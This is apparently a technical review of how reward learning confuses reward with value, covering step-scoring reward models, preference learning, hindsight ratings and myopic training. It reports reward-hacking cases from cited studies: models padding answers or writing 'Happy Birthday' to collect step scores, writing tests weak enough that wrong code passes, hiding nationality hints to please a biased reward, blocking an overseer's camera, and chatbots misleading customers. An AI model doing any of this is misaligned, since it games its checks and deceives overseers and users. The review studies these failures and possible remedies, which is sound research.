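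Delta subtracts the later score from the earlier one, whereas the changes in the table were the new score minus the old one. Its sign is therefore the opposite of a reward for progress. Delta works because, from any step before the last, the remaining Delta rewards add up to exactly that step's score, however many steps follow. This turns the task into a series of one-step problems, like those of a chatbot that maximises each response's score separately.

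The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the benchmark MATH when the model always chooses its most likely next token.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers + sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers + Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers + Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The figure for the summed scores comes from the first of five rounds of training, because performance got much worse later. The remedies prevented the collapse, but even the best improved on the reward for correct answers alone by less than one percentage point. In tests on artificially padded solutions, subtracting a fixed penalty per step or dividing by the length could still favour some kinds of repetition. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Clip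 and Delta among the ways to stop models from padding their answers.

### Using the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues addressed the problem differently, by defining a solution's value as its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. Researchers already used the lowest score to pick the best of several finished solutions, on the principle that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Training on the lowest score therefore matches how they used the scorer for selection.

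To do this without rewriting the training algorithm, they multiplied each score rᵢ by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/τ) / (sum of exp(−rⱼ/τ) over all steps j)

When τ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the weighted sum is close to that score. In the example, padding no longer helps.

With this change, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best version of the model averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on correct answers. It needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. When Cheng and colleagues added correct answers for a tenth of the problems, the average rose to 53.3%.

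Without those answers, the model found another exploit at around step 270. It began to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The score for each step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports an exploit that made answers shorter. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, the model correctly stated the two cases and stopped. Summing positive scores would not explain either failure, because it rewards longer answers.

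The lowest score is also the wrong summary for a value estimate, because a hard problem may have a low chance of success at the first step even if the solution turns out to be perfect. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of how easy these models are to fool, therefore uses the last step's score for models that estimate the chance of success and the lowest score for models that look for the first error.

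### Whose progress to reward

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's reward should be how much the step changes the chance of success. That chance depends on which model completes the remaining steps. Using the model in training adds no information, because standard training already works out how much better each step is than that model's average.

They therefore measure progress with a second policy, the *prover*, which should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a useful step raises the model's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. If the prover keeps the best of K attempts, the formula for hard labels gives the prover's chance of success before and after the step.

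| Prover | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any point, and a very weak one fails whether or not the step was useful, so neither is much help in distinguishing useful steps from useless ones.

Setlur and colleagues tested this on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Models rewarded for progress as well as correct answers were over 7% more accurate than models rewarded for correct answers alone, and they learned about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both models, even though it was weaker than the larger one.

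They also tried the prover's action values instead of the changes in value. The model then began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that earns a high score because a strong prover can still find the answer after it. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, the model wrote the correct formula but then gave 104,005 instead of 12,650.

This failure resembles other cases of an agent collecting value for standing still, though it probably had a different cause. Setlur and colleagues' method weights each step by its own process score, not by the total of later scores. With enough samples of every possible step, action values and advantages would have the same effect, since they differ only by a constant in each state. Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. Training samples only a few of the possible steps, so a trivial step with a large positive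 score can become more likely before the model tries anything better. Subtracting the value before the step removes most of that score.

So value can do harm even when it isn't summed, by making learning less reliable. The experiment by Gao and colleagues is closer to the theory because its padded solutions had a higher total reward.

### Scoring only the final answer

Developers can avoid step scores by rewarding only the outcome. It might seem that much longer solutions would then require vastly more data, because one number has to account for all the steps. Jia and colleagues show that the cost is more modest under certain conditions. Suppose that a learner sees N complete trajectories of H steps and the total reward of each, and fits a reward for every step so that the sums match. Its error in predicting the performance of a policy is then at most proportional to

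H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / N)

Here M is the number of reward functions the learner considers, one of which must be correct, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures how much more often any action in any state occurs under the policy than in the data. Going from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the bound by about 32 if C stays the same.

The theorem guarantees accurate totals but not accurate rewards for each step, so the learned reward can still contain harmless shaping. The main limitation is that C must be small. If the trained model repeats itself and no solution in the data does, C is enormous and the bound gives no guarantee about padding.

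### Credit for single tokens

Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model on people's comparisons directly, so that preferred responses become more likely relative to a fixed reference model. One can read a score for every token off the trained model:

token score = b × log(π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far))

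π is the trained model, π_ref the reference model, and b a constant that sets how far the two may differ. The sum of the token scores takes the place of the response's reward in the logistic formula.

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that a language model trained in this way is secretly an action-value function. The argument resembles the one about noisy demonstrators. A language model gives every possible next token a number and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. If the model is the best policy for some reward, with a penalty for departing from the reference model, the numbers can be read as action values. The token score is then

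r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s is the text so far, s′ is the text with the new token, and V includes the expected penalty. This is an advantage, or equivalently a shaped reward.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the response starts with "The capital is". If the next word is "Canberra", the expected reward rises, so that word gets a high score. The full stop after it gets a score close to zero, although the person may care only about the finished answer. A token's score therefore depends on what it makes likely as well as what it is worth in itself.

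As with shaping, the values cancel when people compare complete responses to the same prompt, so the method can learn to rank responses correctly without separating reward from value at each token.

A lemma in *From r to Q* shows that one can recover the reward if the action values are known exactly. Text only ever grows, and any given text has just one history. One can start at the last token, where there is no future and the reward equals the action value, and work backwards with

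r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s′)

For a fixed reference model, each set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward function. In practice, comparisons determine the action values only up to an additive constant that can differ between states, which is enough to identify the best responses but not the reward for each token.

The total score of an unfinished response is unsafe to treat as reward because it still includes the value of the text so far. That value helps in deciding which of several drafts to continue, but an agent that collected the total repeatedly would have a reason to stay at a promising draft rather than finish it.

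*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how these implied rewards change during training, using a term that compares the tokens of two responses and is larger when the tokens match. This suggests that a response may gain reward by sharing words with a preferred one, which is a problem of generalisation rather than of mixing reward with value.

### Agents on long tasks

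An agent that repairs a large computer program may take hundreds of actions before anyone can check the result. Developers could score each action by how likely the repair is to succeed after it. If they added up these scores, an agent with a nearly finished repair could earn more by running harmless checks than by finishing.

This prediction extends the results for maths problems to a different kind of task. The experiments by Gao, Cheng and Setlur and their respective colleagues all used maths problems whose answers a program could check, and Cheng and colleagues limited each response to 8,192 tokens. Knox and colleagues base their argument about conversations on theory and grid worlds. None of these studies directly tests whether a long-task agent has confused reward with value.

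Bad behaviour alone would not show whether reward learning had recovered reward or value. For example, an agent might change a program's tests so that they always pass, which exploits a flaw in how developers check the outcome. Rewarding only changes in the chance of passing would still reward this. The polite phrases in Cheng and colleagues' experiment are similar, because the scorer was wrong about them.

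A better test would keep the scorer fixed and change only how training combines its scores. Gao and colleagues' comparison nearly does this. With the same kind of scorer, the model solved 11% of problems when training summed the scores and 31% when training used Delta. For a long task, researchers could compare the sum of scores with the sum of changes and see whether the agent stops lingering in promising positions. They would also need a task with a known reward to calculate the value of each position and check whether the scores follow reward or value.

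## Ways to separate reward from value

In the maths experiments, a program could check whether the final answer was correct. Most tasks have no such program, so engineers have to separate reward from value using people's judgements alone, or train the agent in a way that ensures mixing the two does no harm.

### Learning both functions at once

If people choose by bootstrapped return, the learner can have a second function, V̂, for what they expect after the last state. The predicted choice becomes

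P(A over B) = σ(R̂(A) + V̂(last state of A) − R̂(B) − V̂(last state of B))

Marklund and Van Roy suggest neural networks for both r̂ and V̂. Training minimises the same loss as before, but over the two functions together. Engineers then discard V̂ and train the agent on r̂.

The learner can tell the two functions apart only because r̂ counts at every step and V̂ counts once, at the end. With some data, this difference is not enough to separate them. If every segment is a single step and the reward can depend on the action, r̂ = Q and V̂ = 0 fit the choices perfectly, and an agent trained on Q stays on the top rung. If both segments in every pair start in the same state, the shaped reward r + V(s′) − V(s) fits perfectly with V̂ = 0. This shaped reward is harmless in the same environment, but it is not the true reward.

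The Alignment Theorem assumes that people compare segments of every length and from every starting state, which avoids both problems. On the ladder, two-step segments that start on different rungs are already enough to determine r̂ up to a constant.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid where the top right corner had a reward of 1 and every other cell had 0. They simulated two people with this reward. One believed the walls were solid, and the other believed a robot leaving on one side would reappear on the opposite side. Both chose between three-step random walks by bootstrapped return, with logistic noise. The learner recovered the same reward from both, although their choices differed.

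It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale from the lowest reward (0) to the highest (1). At three to five seconds per answer, that is 12 to 21 hours of work for a 25-cell grid. The researchers had made the test harder by removing all pairs that ended in the same cell.

Multiplying the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower, because large differences in value hide small differences in reward. If two segments have equal reward but their end states differ by 8 in value, a person picks the one with the worse end state about once in 3,000 comparisons. Giving that segment 1 more reward raises the rate to about once in 1,100, and it takes thousands of answers to notice the change. Making all segments end in the same cell sped up learning, especially when the values were large, because the end-state values then cancel. But segments from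 a real agent rarely end in the same state.

The grid is also an easy test, because the robot can stay at the goal and both simulated people value the goal most. A learner that mistook value for reward would have sent the robot to the same place. So the experiment shows that the method can estimate the reward, but not that it prevents bad behaviour. Van Roy presents the method as an attempt to fix the conflation of reward and value, and adds no new tests.

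### When people choose in some other way

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what each learner recovers from unlimited data if its model of people is wrong. "Yes" in the table means the learned reward ranks policies as the person would, at least in the same environment.

| How people choose | Partial return learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped return learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
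| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner does well when people choose by partial return because it can set V̂ to 0. When they choose by regret, it can again set V̂ to 0 and learn the advantage as the reward, but this fails if the advantage is based on wrong beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that the treasure hunter's row of cells wraps around would lead the robot to keep pushing against the left wall.

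The regret learner fails in the first row because it assumes that every state has an action with no regret. Suppose an agent in a good state can stay there with a slightly negative reward, or move with zero reward to a bad state where every step has a reward of -1. In one-step clips, people who choose by partial return slightly prefer the move, so the regret learner ranks moving as the best action.

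The table favours bootstrapped return, but it compares only three ways of choosing. The method also assumes that people's expectations depend only on the last state. Van Roy points out that people may track a different state from the one the learner uses. Someone who saw the agent hesitate on the top rung earlier in a clip may expect less from it than someone who saw only the last frame. The learner can then account for the difference only by adjusting r̂.

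### Fitting regret, or skipping the reward

A regret learner needs V* for its current guess at the reward, and V* changes whenever the guess does. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), use a shortcut from the earlier delivery experiment. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as coins and roadblocks, and calculate in advance how much of each feature various candidate policies would collect. Each policy's value is then a weighted sum of those amounts, and the highest value serves as an estimate of V*.

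The shortcut works only if some candidate is close to the best policy. Even on the small delivery map, the training loss tended to rise and fall in cycles, so the researchers kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the final one.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna et al., 2023) avoids estimating V*. For the noisy expert from the section on demonstrations, the advantage of an action is the logarithm of its probability. The learner can therefore score a segment by summing log π(a | s) over its steps, put the scores into the logistic formula, and adjust the policy π until the formula predicts people's choices. The learner never produces a reward function, so an agent has no learned reward to collect by waiting on the top rung.

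The policy still reflects people's beliefs, so if they are wrong about which actions are best, it copies their mistakes. If the ladder's buttons are reversed, it presses the wrong one.

Raters may find it easier to predict what the agent they are watching will do than what an ideal agent would do. *SP3O* relies on this. In its choice model, the value at the end of a segment is the reward the current policy would get from there. If the agent always stopped on the top rung, that rung would have a value of 0, however close the key is.

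In each round of training, the agent acts, the algorithm cuts its trajectories into segments, and several judges compare each pair of segments. The algorithm uses the inverse of the logistic function to turn the share of votes into a difference in return. If 37 of 50 judges prefer segment A to segment B, the difference is log(37/13), or about 1.05. The algorithm then makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely, in proportion to this difference.

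*SP3O* proves that the direction of improvement is the same as for the full task if judges correctly estimate the value at the end of each segment and the policy has not yet changed from the one they watched. Errors in their estimates can push the policy in the wrong direction.

The robot experiments used a simulated judge that looked up the rewards that actually followed each segment, so they did not test how well people can make this estimate. The judge gave 50 answers for each pair. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, this implies 900 pairs and 45,000 answers per update, or 4.5 million over 100 updates. *SP3O* acknowledges that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

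A second experiment trained the language model GPT-J to write less toxic text, with single sentences as segments. A sentence was labeled as preferred over another if a classifier gave it a toxicity score at least 0.05 lower. *SP3O* did consistently better than an online version of DPO and about as well as P3O, the algorithm it extends. When the texts grew from 64 to 128 and 256 tokens, *SP3O* reduced toxicity faster while the other two became slower. But the classifier scored each sentence by itself and did not predict what would follow, so this experiment provides little evidence about value.

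### Teaching people to judge differently

One can also ask people to follow the learner's model of them, instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game. In their simplest intervention, they showed each segment's partial return or regret next to the clip. Computing these values requires the true reward, which nobody has in a real application, so they treat the intervention as a proof of concept.

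They also trained two groups of people to calculate different scores. One group learned the "score so far", which is the partial return. The other learned the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most that the van could still earn. This second score is the bootstrapped return with V*, which ranks segments from a shared start as regret does. Both groups practised on twelve pairs with feedback, and the instructions also explained how not to choose.

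The last intervention changed only the question. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked other groups either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage preferences based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage preferences based on regret.

The table shows how often people's answers matched the choice that the target score implies, without noise.

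| Intervention | Target | People, treated and control | Match, control | Match, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the score | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train in one game, test in another | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
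| Train in one game, test in another | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the score and training people in the same game had clear effects. The new question shifted people's choices towards partial return but not measurably towards regret, which they already followed fairly closely. Even when asked about immediate outcomes, people still chose partly by how the van's prospects had changed, and the effect was noticeable. This agrees with the Enduro experiment, where contractors rewarded progress although they were told to judge only what happened in the clip.

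People trained on partial return in one game also followed it in a second, a spaceship game with different rewards, but training on regret did not carry over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason, because people in the regret group found it harder to concentrate (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated themselves worse at the calculation.

People also agreed less with partial return, the rule they found easier. After training in the delivery game, they rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the biggest possible final score. Ignoring the future apparently felt wrong to them, so it may be hard to keep up over weeks of paid work.

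Another experiment added tunnels that took the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. Here the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people add up the rewards and the change in value, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret.

Answers that fit the model better usually led to better reward functions, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this by comparing curves, without a statistical test. The main exception was training on partial return in the delivery game. The data contained too few segments that reached the goal early, so the learner could not determine the constant added to every step. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such segments improved the results. Answers that fit the model well can therefore still give the learner a reward that makes the van behave badly.

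The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated several hundred choices as independent although they came from nine or ten people. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, mostly to make sure the rest understood the game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers to more than one kind of question. In their lottery example, answers based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, and answers based on regret show that buying a ticket was a mistake. To separate reward from value, researchers could ask two questions about the same clips, one about what happened and one about what is likely to happen next. None of these experiments tested learning from both sets of answers together.

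### Judging in hindsight

Raters have less to predict if they see what happened next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to chatbots in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). In their main example, a customer asks a shop assistant whether a television has a certain feature. The customer may be pleased to hear that it does and give a good rating before finding out that it does not. Training on such ratings taught language models to mislead customers.

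In the hindsight version, the rating comes after a language model simulates what follows, such as the customer buying the television and discovering the missing feature. Liang and colleagues found that models trained this way served customers better, both in simulations and in a study with people. They also tested the method on restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

Hindsight differs from showing longer segments because the learner still assigns the whole judgement to the original response. The score therefore includes later rewards and remains an estimate of value, but one based on an outcome instead of a guess. This is the right kind of score for a chatbot that maximises each response's score separately.

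Correct ratings are not enough to separate reward from value when an agent adds up its rewards. Suppose raters see a clip that ends with the agent on the top rung, just before it takes the key. They correctly judge the clip to be good, and the learner may reward the top rung, so the agent starts to wait there. When raters see it waiting, they rate the behavior lower, and the reward for the top rung falls again. Continued feedback might stop the waiting for good or make it come and go, and we cannot tell which from the shop experiments.

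The method also depends on seeing outcomes soon enough to use them. A simulation can avoid a long wait, but the results are then subject to errors in the simulation instead of errors in people's forecasts. Van Roy suggests another way to save effort with long trajectories, in which an AI system compares them and gives a short reason, and the person only agrees or disagrees. The person then relies on the AI system to identify what matters.

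### Looking only one step ahead

Another approach accepts that people's feedback contains value and has the agent maximise only its immediate score, as chatbot training usually does.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, which uses this approach. A trainer watches an agent play a game such as Tetris and presses a button for good or bad behaviour. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. Its discount factor is effectively 0, since the trainer has already considered the action's consequences.

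In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), Knox and Stone tested higher discount factors. People gave more praise than punishment, so agents that looked further ahead could find loops with a positive total reward and avoid the goal. Knox and Stone called these loops "positive circuits". Ho and colleagues later found the same flaw in the training of virtual dogs.

Knox and Stone then made the task endless by having the agent start again after it reached the goal. Reaching the goal no longer ended the praise, and agents with high discount factors learned successfully. This works if the feedback is close to the advantage plus a constant, because the constant no longer affects the best policy. It would not help if the feedback were V, as the repeating ladder showed. Even in endless tasks, too much praise caused problems when the agent updated its estimates mostly for nearby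 states.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models and other agents. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. For each action, the agent receives

training reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval reflects how useful they expect the action to be later. Training does not pass any later reward back to the action. If the approval equals γ × V(s′), the sum of the immediate reward and the approval is the action value, and the agent behaves as well as one that plans ahead.

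Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that wrong programs passed.
- A language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, with a reward that was biased against foreign applicants. Ordinary training taught it to pass on hints about nationality in the summary.
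- An agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes.

*MONA* prevented these strategies, which all need one action to prepare for a later one. It does not prevent an exploit that increases reward within a single step, such as a polite phrase that a scorer incorrectly scores as sound mathematics. The tasks tested exploits in general and did not use reward functions containing a known amount of value.

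The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer wouldn't recognise it as good. For example, an unusual chess move that wins twenty moves later gets no credit if the overseer thinks it is a blunder, though an agent trained on the final result could discover it.

Farquhar and colleagues' method also requires overseers to approve actions without hindsight. If they wait to see how an action turned out, later outcomes influence training again, and the agent can gain by manipulating those outcomes. Overseers who approve actions in advance avoid this problem but have to rely on their own forecasts.

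### Rewarding changes in the learned function

An agent can also receive the change in the learned function instead of the function itself. Write L for the learned function. Each step then gives

γL(s′) − L(s)

This is the shaping term from before, with L as the potential. Without discounting, the term sums to zero around any loop, so we don't need to assume anything about how value got into L. The remedies for step scores use the same cancellation.

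Cancellation removes too much if there is no other reward. In a task that never ends, the discounted changes add up to −L(first state) whatever the agent does, so every policy is equally good. If the episode ends, the total also includes γᵀ × L(last state), so it depends on where and when the episode ends, but not on what happened along the way. In the delivery game without discounting, a van would gain L when it reached a coin and lose the same amount when it drove on, and a long detour over brick roads would not lower its total reward.

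Engineers can avoid this problem by adding the change in L to a reward they trust, as in ordinary shaping. For the ladder, the trusted reward could be 100 for the key and 0 for everything else. But someone has to supply that reward, so the method speeds up learning where the goal is already known rather than discovering the goal.

### What each remedy has to know

The remedies ask for different knowledge, and an engineer may have one kind without the others.

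| Remedy | What it assumes about people | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learn r̂ and V̂ together | Fixed expectations that depend on the last state, and may be wrong | Segments of at least two steps with different starts |
| Fit a regret model | They know which actions are best | A way to calculate V* for any reward |
| *Contrastive Preference Learning* | They know which actions are best | Noisy-expert model of the policy |
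| *SP3O* | They can predict the current agent | New answers throughout training |
| Train or question people | They can follow the chosen rule | Time for training, and checks that it worked |
| Hindsight | They recognise a good outcome | Real or simulated outcomes |
| One step ahead | They can rank the actions in each state | Oversight of every kind of action |
| Reward changes | Nothing about expectations | A trusted reward for outcomes |

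Learning r̂ and V̂ together comes closest to recovering the reward itself when people misunderstand the environment. This makes it attractive for tasks where AI systems are supposed to know more than the people who judge them. But it has the least evidence from real people, because all the choices it was tested on came from a simulation that followed the same model the method assumes.

Marklund and colleagues think perfect separation may be too difficult for any method of this kind, and in their three-state environment even slight conflation can do severe harm. The error in the grid experiment was 0.1. A tenth of that, roughly 1% of the goal's reward, was enough to trap an agent when ε was 0.01. If the error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, as sampling errors usually do, reaching 0.01 would take about 1.5 million comparisons instead of 15,000.

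The objection is weaker in environments where an agent can stay at the goal, or can't linger just before it. Van Roy also suggests that the agent keep learning while it acts and check with people when a mistake about the reward could be harmful. That limits the damage if the agent can tell where its estimate is uncertain, but a learner with the wrong model of how people choose may be confident in the wrong reward.

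An agent that looks only one step ahead needs value in its reward, so the same objection does not apply to it. Suppose such an agent moves towards the state with the higher learned reward in the three-state environment with M = 20 and ε = 1/15. With the true reward, it never leaves the common state, because the instrumental state carries a penalty of 1. It reaches the goal if β, the weight on value, is above about 0.056, including when β is 1. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward behaves well only while β is below 0.126. Asking raters to ignore the future would therefore help the long-run agent but could leave the one-step agent stuck, so engineers need to know how far ahead the agent will plan before they write the question for raters.
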